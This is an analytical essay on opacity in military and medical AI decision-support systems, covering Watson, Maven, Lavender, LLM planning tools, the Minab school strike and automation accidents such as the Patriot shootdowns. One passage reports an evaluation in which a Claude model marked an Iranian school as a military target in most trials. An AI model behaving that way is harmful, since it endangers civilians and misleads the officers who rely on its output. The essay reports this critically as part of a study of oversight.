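Watson for Oncology, the main civilian test of the Watson name, recommended treatments for individual cancer patients and left the decision to their doctors. IBM trained it with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. By 2018, IBM claimed that 230 hospitals used it and that it covered 13 cancers, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). IBM also claimed that the system's recommendations came from real patients' data.

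In July 2018, the medical news site STAT published *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*. The article relied on slides that Andrew Norden, then a senior health executive at IBM Watson, presented in June and July 2017. DOTmed reports that IBM Watson Health's management received the slides.

The slides cited "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, the software suggested treating a lung cancer patient who had severe bleeding with a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering believed that this was a test case, not a real patient. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) states that no patients were harmed.

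*IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, says the documents attributed the problem to Watson's training. IBM's engineers and the cancer centre had trained it on a small number of hypothetical cases instead of real patient data, and on the recommendations of a few specialists. This contradicts what IBM was telling customers. The Daily Beast quotes a doctor at a Florida hospital who told IBM, "We bought it for marketing", and thought the product was worthless.

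The slides are good evidence that IBM's staff saw serious faults, since the company had no obvious motive to exaggerate them internally. But a collection of bad examples does not give an error rate. IBM replied that it had improved the software in response to client feedback and new scientific evidence, and had issued 11 releases in the previous year.

Several hospitals compared the software's recommendations with their own doctors' decisions. At Manipal Hospital in Bengaluru, India, it agreed with a panel of specialists in 93 per cent of 638 breast cancer cases. The researchers generously counted a case as agreement if the software listed the panel's choice as either "recommended" or "for consideration". At Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea, the software agreed with the doctors for only about 49 per cent of 656 colon cancer patients.

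Neither figure measures how often the software was right. Doctors in different countries have different drugs and guidelines, so some disagreement may only reflect differences between Korean and New York practice. High agreement does not prove the software is useful either, because a program that always repeats what doctors would have decided adds nothing to their decision. To find out whether the advice was good, researchers would have had to compare how patients fared with and without it.

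IBM has since given up the product. In 2022 it sold much of the data and analysis business of Watson Health, the division responsible for the product, to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

A doctor who knew the drug's warning label could have rejected the dangerous recommendation without understanding the software. But she could not have told from a recommendation that it was based on a few specialists' views on invented patients. In Burrell's terms, this opacity came from secrecy and had little to do with complicated mathematics. IBM knew how it had trained the product, and a plain description of that training would have let hospitals judge how far to trust it.

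### Watson in the US Army

The best-documented military use of Watson is in vehicle maintenance. The US Army's Logistics Support Activity (LOGSA) tested it on the Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle, in a pilot that began in 2016, according to GovConWire (2017). The software predicted failures by combining technical manuals and repair records with readings from sensors on the vehicles.

According to an IBM paper on the project, the data covered 15 years of maintenance history and more than five billion sensor readings, and the pilot tracked more than 350 vehicles. An IBM executive put the number at 300 vehicles, or about a tenth of the Stryker fleet, in Washington Technology's *Watson helps IBM win recompete of Army logistics contract* (2017).

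In September 2017 the Army renewed its contract with IBM for $135 million, continuing a 2012 agreement on cloud computing, although the headlines focused on Watson. Nextgov's *Army Logistics Renews $135M Cloud Contract* (2017) describes the analysis of vehicle data as an addition to standard cloud services. The Army received more than one Watson product. Becker's Hospital Review mentions the Watson IoT Equipment Advisor, which analyses data from military equipment, and R&D World also lists Watson Explorer, a tool for searching and analysing documents and data.

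According to Mönch's *2018 AUSA Global Force Symposium & Exposition End of Day Report* (2018), an IBM representative said at a trade show in 2018 that the pilot had avoided about $11.6 million in engine repairs and replacements in one year. The figure is hard to verify because when a mechanic replaces a part that the software predicts will fail, nobody learns whether it would have failed. The Army could have found out by leaving some of the suspect parts in place and counting the breakdowns, though this would have risked stranding vehicles.

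Mönch also reports that the Army applied the pilot's analytics to air clearance, the process of deciding how to transport a shipment. Other uses were only planned or suggested in 2017. The new contract was meant to extend the maintenance work beyond the pilot. Outside defence, an IBM manager suggested that the Census Bureau could use Watson to take the first calls from the public in the 2020 census.

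None of these uses involves choosing targets. Opacity also matters less in maintenance than in targeting, because a mechanic who doubts a prediction can often inspect the engine, and a false alarm wastes money and working time. An intelligence officer who doubts that a building is an enemy headquarters usually cannot go and check. Watson's record with the Strykers is therefore poor evidence of how well similar software would perform in targeting.

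### The IBM Defense Model

IBM's newer military product works differently from the quiz system and is meant for tasks closer to combat. IBM (2025) announced the general availability of the IBM Defense Model on 29 October 2025. IBM developed it with Janes, a company that supplies defence intelligence from open sources. The product is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes its answers in ordinary sentences. It belongs to IBM's Granite family, and IBM delivers it through watsonx.ai, a platform that keeps part of the Watson name.

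A manager at Janes told DefenseScoop (2025) that the first version was mainly meant to support operational planning and intelligence work. IBM's announcement, which Pipeline reprinted, adds wargaming and simulation, and IBM's product page mentions "threat and countermeasure planning"; all of these uses are advisory. The first version can run on classified networks and on computers with no outside connection.

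In August 2026, IBM was also still advertising that the model speeds up decision-making "by up to 85%". IBM does not say what it compared the model with, and "up to" would be true even if most users saved very little time. The figure also does not measure the quality of the decisions.

An LLM is harder to examine than DeepQA. DeepQA lists rival answers and scores each one against separate kinds of evidence, which makes an evidence profile possible. An LLM produces its text a few characters or a word at a time and does not ordinarily build such a list. Its developers can calculate how probable each word was, but a sentence made of probable words can still be false. An LLM's text may read as smoothly when the evidence is weak as when it is strong, without anything like Watson's question marks.

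IBM and Janes try to reduce this problem by connecting the model to Janes' continuously updated data. According to the text in Pipeline, this helps to reduce hallucinations, or false statements that an LLM presents as fact. If the model cites the record it used, an analyst can check whether it copied a missile's range correctly. She cannot check a proposed plan this way, because no record contains a new plan. She would have to work through its assumptions herself, which takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

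## How current military systems rank targets and draft plans

Armed forces already use software for work much closer to combat than Watson's predictions for the Stryker. Some programs find objects in images, some score people or buildings as possible targets, and some write summaries and draft plans. Large products now combine these functions, so one program may detect objects, a second may rank them as possible targets, and a third may summarize the ranked list for an officer.

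### Detecting objects: the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone video automatically. Google, the original partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The data company Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System, a platform for planning and directing operations.

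Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. Image-recognition models trained on millions of labelled pictures search the images for military objects. They draw a box around each object and give it a label and, usually, a confidence score.

Yellow boxes on the user's screen mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component, the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", proposes a weapons platform and a munition for each target. According to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian report that follows The Times, the proposals in NATO's version account for the nearest available forces, the time to strike and the fuel required.

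A planner could check much of such a proposal with a map and a fuel table. The detections are harder to check, because she can judge whether a box contains a lorry but cannot find out why the model labelled the lorry a rocket launcher.

She also loses information when the software merges its sources into one picture. A symbol on the map may be based on five independent sensors or on a single old report, and she has to open the underlying records to find out which. A missing blue outline could mean either that there is no protected site or that nobody has entered the site in the database.

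Officials mostly praise Maven's speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency then oversaw it, said in March 2026 that it could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also reports that about 20 people in an Army corps used it to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. These figures don't measure how many recommendations were correct.

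The US military has adopted Maven widely. In a letter of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg said that it would become a "program of record", which gives it stable, long-term funding. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story, put the deadline for this change at the end of September. The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly whether it met that deadline.

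A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Many of them probably do not work on targeting. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among Maven's uses. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Harper reported in November that the Coast Guard also plans to adopt it (2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

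NATO ordered its version of Maven in March 2025, without a competitive tender, and announced on 30 June 2026 that the system was fully operational. A Bulgarian article, *Американският изкуствен интелект, който преобразява НАТО в по-опасна военна машина*, explains that this readiness was only "technical". NATO had accredited Maven for its secret network, but the system did not yet have all its data feeds and trained staff. France and Germany have reservations about depending on an American company, according to Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, while Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands have chosen Palantir products. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported on 30 November that Poland had also signed a contract for Maven.

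Palantir says that Maven does not make lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets. By that description, Maven is a decision-support system, although its recommendations may lead to a strike within minutes.

### Scoring people and buildings: Lavender and the Gospel

Maven's detectors mostly look for things with a recognisable shape. A program that looks for members of an armed group must instead infer membership from people's behaviour and contacts, because membership has no shape to detect.

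+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli site Local Call, describes a program that rates people as potential targets. The article's sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a rating from 1 to 100. A higher rating meant the person was more likely to be a member of the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

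A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine". The machine would use hundreds or thousands of features, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. People would choose the first features, and the machine would later find others by itself.

Human Rights Watch (2024) gives more technical detail, taken partly from a 2023 presentation by the unit's head of AI. The presentation describes "positive unlabeled learning", in which the training data contain some known members of a group and many people whose status is unknown. The program learns what the known members have in common and looks for the same traits in everyone else. Human Rights Watch believes the tool in the presentation was either Lavender or another built on the same technology.

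This method makes mistakes hard to count. Only a separate investigation can show whether an unlabelled person with a high score is a member whom intelligence staff had missed or a civilian who resembles the members in the training data.

According to +972's sources, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand about two weeks into the war and found 90 per cent correct. The army then approved Lavender for general use against suspected junior militants. At its peak, Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that the person was male, because the groups' military wings had no women. Officers also had to consider the likely harm to others before a strike.

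If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Sampling error in the 300 cases would put the true rate between roughly 7 and 13 per cent, so the small sample is not the main problem with this estimate.

A bigger problem is that the article is unclear about what the checkers counted as correct. It says at one point that they tested for "affiliation with Hamas" and at another that the 10 per cent were not in its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, and one source said that the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers counted government or civil defence workers as correct identifications, more than 10 per cent of the people selected were not lawful targets.

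Officers could also change the threshold, the rating above which a person became a target. One source said they lowered it on days when they ran short of targets. In an invented example, a threshold of 90 selects 10,000 people, of whom 9,000 are militants. Lowering it to 80 adds another 10,000, of whom 6,000 are militants. The error rate for the whole list rises from 10 to 25 per cent. Among the people added it is 40 per cent, so an officer who still relied on the first test would badly underestimate the risk.

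The ratings also did not show who was holding a phone at the time of an attack. According to one source, the most common mistake occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The army reportedly used a program called "Where's Daddy?" to alert officers when a marked person entered his family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but did not confirm any further technical details.

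The Gospel does a similar job for buildings. Human Rights Watch reports that it produces lists of the family homes of suspected militants, military sites such as tunnels, and civilian structures that the army attacks to put pressure on the population. Less is known about how it works. Human Rights Watch infers that it probably uses the same kind of machine learning as Lavender. No one has published an error rate for it comparable to Lavender's.

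The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement to The Guardian, they described the tool as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people the army may attack. The IDF also deny using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. They say analysts must examine each target independently and commanders assess the expected civilian harm for every strike.

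Part of this disagreement may be about wording, because a database can store ratings that another program has calculated. But the denial that Israel uses AI to predict who is a militant is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which an Israeli officer described a tool that does so. The IDF also acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace" in November 2023, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Together, these statements are good evidence that some such tool exists.

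The claims about error rates and review times are weaker because they come from unnamed officers and outsiders cannot check them against the army's records. The IDF's statement describes what its directives require but does not show whether officers followed them in October 2023. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

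It is unclear how technically opaque Lavender is. Human Rights Watch calls its criteria "technically impossible to scrutinize", but the organization had no access to the program. Lavender's scores could come from a simple weighted sum that an analyst can read, much like Watson's evidence profile. If +972's sources are right, officers were not required to find out why Lavender had selected someone or to look at the raw intelligence. They could therefore have approved a strike without knowing why the target was selected, even if the model was easy to read.

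### Language models that summarise and plan

A language model gives its user sentences instead of boxes or scores. Typically, an officer types a question, and ordinary search software finds documents that seem relevant. The software adds them to the model's input with the question, and the model generates an answer. To draft a course of action (a possible plan for a commander), the model may receive the mission, the forces available and the latest intelligence reports.

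As with the IBM Defense Model, the officer can check any records the answer cites, but she cannot see which documents the search missed or which facts the model left out. A list of three plans also looks complete even if a fourth would have been better. She can ask the model to explain its choice, but the explanation may not describe how it produced the answer.

The Pentagon has adopted such models quickly. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for buying commercial technology, announced Thunderforge, a project with Scale AI to use AI agents in planning for US commands in Europe and the Pacific. Edwards reports that staff can also use GenAI.mil, an internal platform that offers Google's Gemini and models from OpenAI and xAI. NATO's version of Maven uses language models too.

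Claude, a model made by Anthropic, has the best-documented link to combat. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax in March 2026, Maven used Claude and was the US military's main AI system while the military carried out thousands of strikes on Iran. The Pentagon had recently labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over Claude's safeguards, and this label complicated Maven's wider adoption.

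Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI helped his staff process vast amounts of data, and that humans decided what to attack and when. Neither his statement nor the Reuters text shows what Claude contributed to any particular strike. It could have summarised reports, helped rank targets or done routine office work.

A later test suggests what can go wrong when general-purpose models choose targets from pictures. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes an experiment by Vals, a company that evaluates AI. Vals gave several models satellite photographs of a school in Minab, Iran, that US missiles had destroyed in February 2026, and asked them to mark military targets, sometimes no more than three. The photographs, taken in 2024 and 2025, showed a wall between the school and a neighbouring military compound.

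Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials when the researchers said the images were real, and in 72 per cent when they said the images came from a video game. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said such use broke its rules.

The experiment is not evidence of how the real school became a target, since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only in September. The set-up was also simpler than a military one, with no intelligence files and no analyst. But it shows that an up-to-date picture is not enough to prevent this mistake, because the wall was visible in the picture the models were given.

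### How opacity builds up

The problem gets worse when each program works from the previous one's output. The following nomination (a proposal to attack a particular target) and its numbers are invented.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Drone video of a depot | "Rocket launcher", confidence 0.80 | The rival label "crane lorry" and the blurred frames |
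| Identity matching | The detection and phone signals nearby | "Belongs to Unit A", confidence 0.75 | A second phone near the lorry, and the date when someone last confirmed who owned the first |
| Ranking | This match and 199 other candidates | Third place on a list of 20 | The scores behind the ranking and the 180 rejected candidates |
| Summary | The list of 20 | "Unit A has a rocket launcher at the depot" | Both confidence scores |

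If the two confidence scores are accurate and the errors are independent, the chance that both the label and the match are right is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The summary sentence does not show that in four out of ten such cases, the lorry is not a launcher, does not belong to Unit A, or both.

The matching program compared phone records, and would have given the same result if the lorry had been carrying a crane. But the phone match may still make the launcher label look more convincing, because an analyst would expect a rocket unit to have a launcher. If someone then files the summary as a new intelligence report, a later search may return it as a second source for the launcher, although it contains no new observation.

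By the time the officer reads the summary, she can no longer see:

- the original video, or the label that the detector almost chose;
- how old the phone record is and who last checked it;
- how confident each program was, and whether its scores match its real success rate;
- which thresholds removed other candidates, and who set them;
- whether several reports come from one observation.

Most of this is opacity in practice, since an engineer with complete logs and enough time could recover nearly everything on the list. She would still have trouble explaining why the detector ranked "rocket launcher" above "crane lorry", because that depends on the learned weights. Even without that explanation, the officer might have avoided the error if the summary had included the rival label and the age of the phone record.

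### The strike on the school in Minab

The clearest known case of an error passing through such a chain began with an outdated database entry. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. They said that the school stood on land that US intelligence had classified years earlier as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and that nobody had corrected the entry. An analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

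Staff entered the site into Maven with the old classification, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier wars, staff had taken hours to prepare target lists, and the officials said that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies.

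The Pentagon had also cut the teams that study the risk to civilians. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no one on it reviewed the school site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

Some of this rests on evidence outsiders can check. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 picture shows a football pitch and play markings. United Nations investigators found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that they also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime, though their report is not binding.

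The details about Maven and its users are allegations, though they come from people with direct knowledge of the inquiry. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that no evidence shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. Nor has anyone shown that a language model helped nominate this target.

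Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). A House bill would make the Pentagon give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The report does not seem to have come out by the end of November.

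### The double black box

In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks describes opaque AI as a black box inside a second one, the secrecy of national security institutions. Congress, the courts and the public are supposed to hold those institutions to account, but they may be unable to see what an agency did with an AI system, let alone how the system reached its output.

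Operators can usually see files that are kept secret from outsiders. A Central Command officer with the right clearance could presumably have looked up the database entry for the Minab site, which a senator could not. But the officer still could not have used her clearance to find out why an image model had labelled a lorry a launcher. Releasing secret files would therefore help the senator more than the officer, and making the model easier to interpret would do little for a senator who cannot get the files.

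Commercial secrecy is a further obstacle, which Deeks's two boxes do not clearly separate out. A supplier may keep its training data, test results or source code confidential, even from the army that uses the product. A government can reduce this problem by requiring access in the contract, without any advance in computer science or public disclosure.

The terms of the contract can also matter to operators. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data in Maven, but that users often have a different idea of what such tools do. Staff who expected the software to catch old intelligence needed to be told that checking the data was their job, and they could understand that without knowing how its image models worked.

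The military already had the analyst's note from 2019, but it was in a different system from the one that supplied the target list. No company was withholding the note, and anyone with access could have read it, so it fits none of these categories.

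## What an operator must know to understand a system

Before the Minab strike, some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but Palantir denied responsibility for that task. The staff may have used the program skilfully every day and still been wrong about what it did. A few well-chosen questions might have exposed the mistake before the war.

"Understanding" is too vague to test, so an operator's knowledge is easier to check if an examiner splits it into separate abilities. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability as separate dimensions of transparency, and an operator may have some of these without the others.

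### Five abilities to test

| The operator can | Question about a Harpy | Question about a target-ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| State what the system responds to | What makes the munition attack a transmitter? | Which kinds of data raise a building's rank? |
| Predict its output in a new case | A listed radar switches off during the dive. What can happen next? | A phone linked to a known militant appears in a warehouse. Will the warehouse enter the top 20? |
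| Name conditions in which it fails | Which friendly or civil radars in this area could match the list? | What missing or outdated record could put a school on the list? |
| Know what it is doing now | Two hours after launch, could the munition still be on patrol? | How old are the data behind this list, and what threshold is in force? |
| Know when to overrule it | What news before launch should make you cancel the mission? | What evidence should make you reject the top-ranked target? |

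A trained Harpy operator should do well on the first three questions, because the answers follow from the munition's rule and target list. She will have more trouble knowing what the munition is doing now, because a radar crew she cannot see determines when it dives. By contrast, the user of a ranking system may be able to see on her screen how old the data is, but have little idea where the warehouse will rank.

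An examiner can mark the prediction question by running the new case through the system, but overruling is harder to mark. Suppose a ranking program is right in 90 of 100 test cases. An operator who accepts every output makes 90 correct decisions without understanding the system. A second operator accepts 81 of the 90 good outputs and rejects six of the ten bad ones. She makes only 87 correct decisions but stops six mistaken nominations. The examiner therefore needs to count good outputs accepted and bad outputs rejected separately. In targeting, the second operator is probably the better one, because staff can often reconsider a wrongly rejected target but cannot undo a strike.

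### Situation awareness and agent transparency

Psychologists have a more general account of what an operator needs to know, called situation awareness. In 1995 Mica Endsley described it as knowledge of a changing environment, built up in three levels. For example, an air defence officer perceives a dot on her screen, comprehends that it is an airliner climbing away from an airport, and projects that it will pass overhead in two minutes. Each level depends on the one before it, so an officer who misreads the dot's altitude will probably also misjudge where the aircraft is going.

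*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapted this idea for the US Army Research Laboratory. Endsley's levels describe what a person knows about the whole situation, while the paper's levels describe what a screen should show her about an "agent", a robot or program that acts with some independence. For a drone looking for a lorry, the paper's levels might work as follows.

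- **Level 1, current actions:** the agent's state, goals and proposed actions. The drone is flying north and plans to search the coast road.
- **Level 2, reasoning:** why it proposes those actions, and what constraints it took into account. The lorry was last seen heading for the coast, and the drone lacks the fuel to search both roads.
- **Level 3, projected outcomes:** what is likely to happen, and how uncertain that is. The drone should reach the road in 12 minutes, with a 60 per cent chance of finding the lorry.

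Unlike Endsley's levels, those of Chen and colleagues do not have to build on one another. Although the researchers advocate transparency, they accept that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, without the reasoning.

They also do not expect transparency to increase trust. An operator who learns that the drone often misses lorries at night should trust it less at night. She should accept good suggestions and reject bad ones, so they classify accepting a bad suggestion as misuse and rejecting a good one as disuse. In another error they list, the operator rightly rejects a suggestion but replaces it with a wrong one of her own. She therefore needs to know what to do instead, as well as when to overrule the machine.

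Each level gives the operator more to read, so Chen and colleagues expect added information to increase workload. Their model is a proposal for designers, and only trials can show whether a display built on it improves decisions.

### Technical and operational predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, distinguishes two meanings of "predictable". Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs its task, especially whether it works in the field as it did in testing. Operational predictability is how far people can anticipate the system's individual actions on a mission.

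A drone in unmapped tunnels may be extremely reliable, and so have high technical predictability, but its operational predictability is low. The same is true of the Harpy.

The opposite combination also exists. A fixed camera at the gate of a base might use software to identify vehicles. The guards would know exactly where it points and, if it works properly, when it will raise an alarm. But after the first snowfall it might start to mistake delivery vans for armoured vehicles, because nobody trained the software on snow.

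These problems need different remedies. More testing in snow would help the guards, but more testing of the Harpy's receiver would not reveal where an enemy radar will be. To limit that uncertainty, planners have to reduce the search area or the time in the air.

One of UNIDIR's proposals was to develop standard metrics for grading predictability and understandability, according to *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*. These grades would have to cover the people as well as the machine, because official inquiries into three sets of accidents show how crews misread machines that were working much as their designers intended.

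### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which would home in on the Patriot's radar.

On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

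The Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, such as whether they answered an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many models available worldwide. The descending Tornado met these criteria and gave no IFF reply, so the crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

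According to MIT Technology Review, the Patriot displays its computers' conclusions as icons, and an icon by itself does not show how easily a friendly aircraft could have produced it. The Patriot crew read the icon correctly but took it to mean that a missile was attacking them, when it meant only that an object fitted a broad set of criteria.

The RAF board found eight groups of contributory factors. Some concerned the machine, including the broad criteria. Others concerned training and communications:

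- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, not the threats specific to Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

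The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Tornado's crew had also relied on a machine whose condition they could not see. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF was faulty, most likely because of a power failure, and that the cockpit might not show some failures of this kind. The navigator checked the switches and found them correctly set. The crew could use the procedure for returning to base without IFF only if they knew the equipment had failed.

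A Patriot battery later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, examined the incidents and reported that the system had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

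The board called the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, but criticised its largely automatic procedure and operators who had learned to trust the software. Such a procedure would suit a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days of the war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

These numbers affect how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose, for illustration, that the system mistakes one flight in 10,000 for a missile and detects every real missile. Over 41,000 flights it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so roughly three alarms in ten would be false. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false. The system would be equally accurate in both cases, but an operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong about a far larger share of them in the first. To judge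 when to overrule the system, she needs to know how common missiles are relative to other flights.

The division of blame is still disputed. Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report* records that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's IFF and stated that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures. The RAF board agreed on both points but also criticised the procedures. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, argued that the Patriot should have been able to tell an aircraft from a much faster rocket, and that if it could not, its crews needed far stricter rules for firing.

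The Defense Science Board admitted that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. But it noted that IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and combines the results with other data on the crew's screens. The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, with comments by his superiors.

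The Aegis recordings show that the system tracked the airliner accurately. The airliner climbed steadily inside its assigned air corridor and sent an ordinary civilian IFF code, but the crew identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter on an attack run. The captain, who was fighting a gun battle with Iranian boats, gave the order to fire about seven minutes after the airliner first appeared on radar.

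The F-14 identification came from a single IFF reply in a military mode. To question an aircraft, the operator had to set a "range gate", the distance from which the equipment accepted replies. He had set it over Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield from which the airliner had just taken off, and the gate did not follow the aircraft automatically. He may therefore have received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, if unusual atmospheric conditions carried the signal further than normal. The investigators could not confirm this. If they were right, the equipment followed a simple rule, and the operator attributed the reply to the wrong aircraft.

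The second error concerned altitude. In the last half-minute or so before the captain's decision, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending. It was climbing, and his own console would have shown this. The captain's adviser on air defence also had the altitude on his display, but passed on the report without looking. The large screens the captain used could not show altitude in real time.

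Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which a person who is certain of what is happening may misperceive information that contradicts it.

Two senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, wrote that it "may have been pivotal" and censured the adviser. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this report alone had been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. The Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn. Crowe also held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the gun battle and letting an airliner fly into it. The US military was judging its own ship and did not have the airliner's flight recorder.

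Crowe argued that Aegis had performed as designed and that nobody had advertised it as capable of identifying types of aircraft. But he also recommended clearer screens that would separate vital information from the rest, possibly with a label such as "ascending" or "descending". A system can therefore collect the right data and still be hard to understand when operators need it.

### Asiana 214 and the autothrottle

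The third case is civilian. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

A 777's autothrottle can hold a chosen speed by adjusting engine power. The crew began the approach too high. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, the pilot pulled the throttle back to idle. This put the autothrottle in "hold" mode, which left engine power where the pilot had set it and no longer corrected the speed. The aircraft slowed, and the crew did not notice in time.

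According to KQED, Asiana argued that the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough to land. They were wrong about what it was doing, even though it had switched to hold mode under a fixed rule that Boeing's engineers knew.

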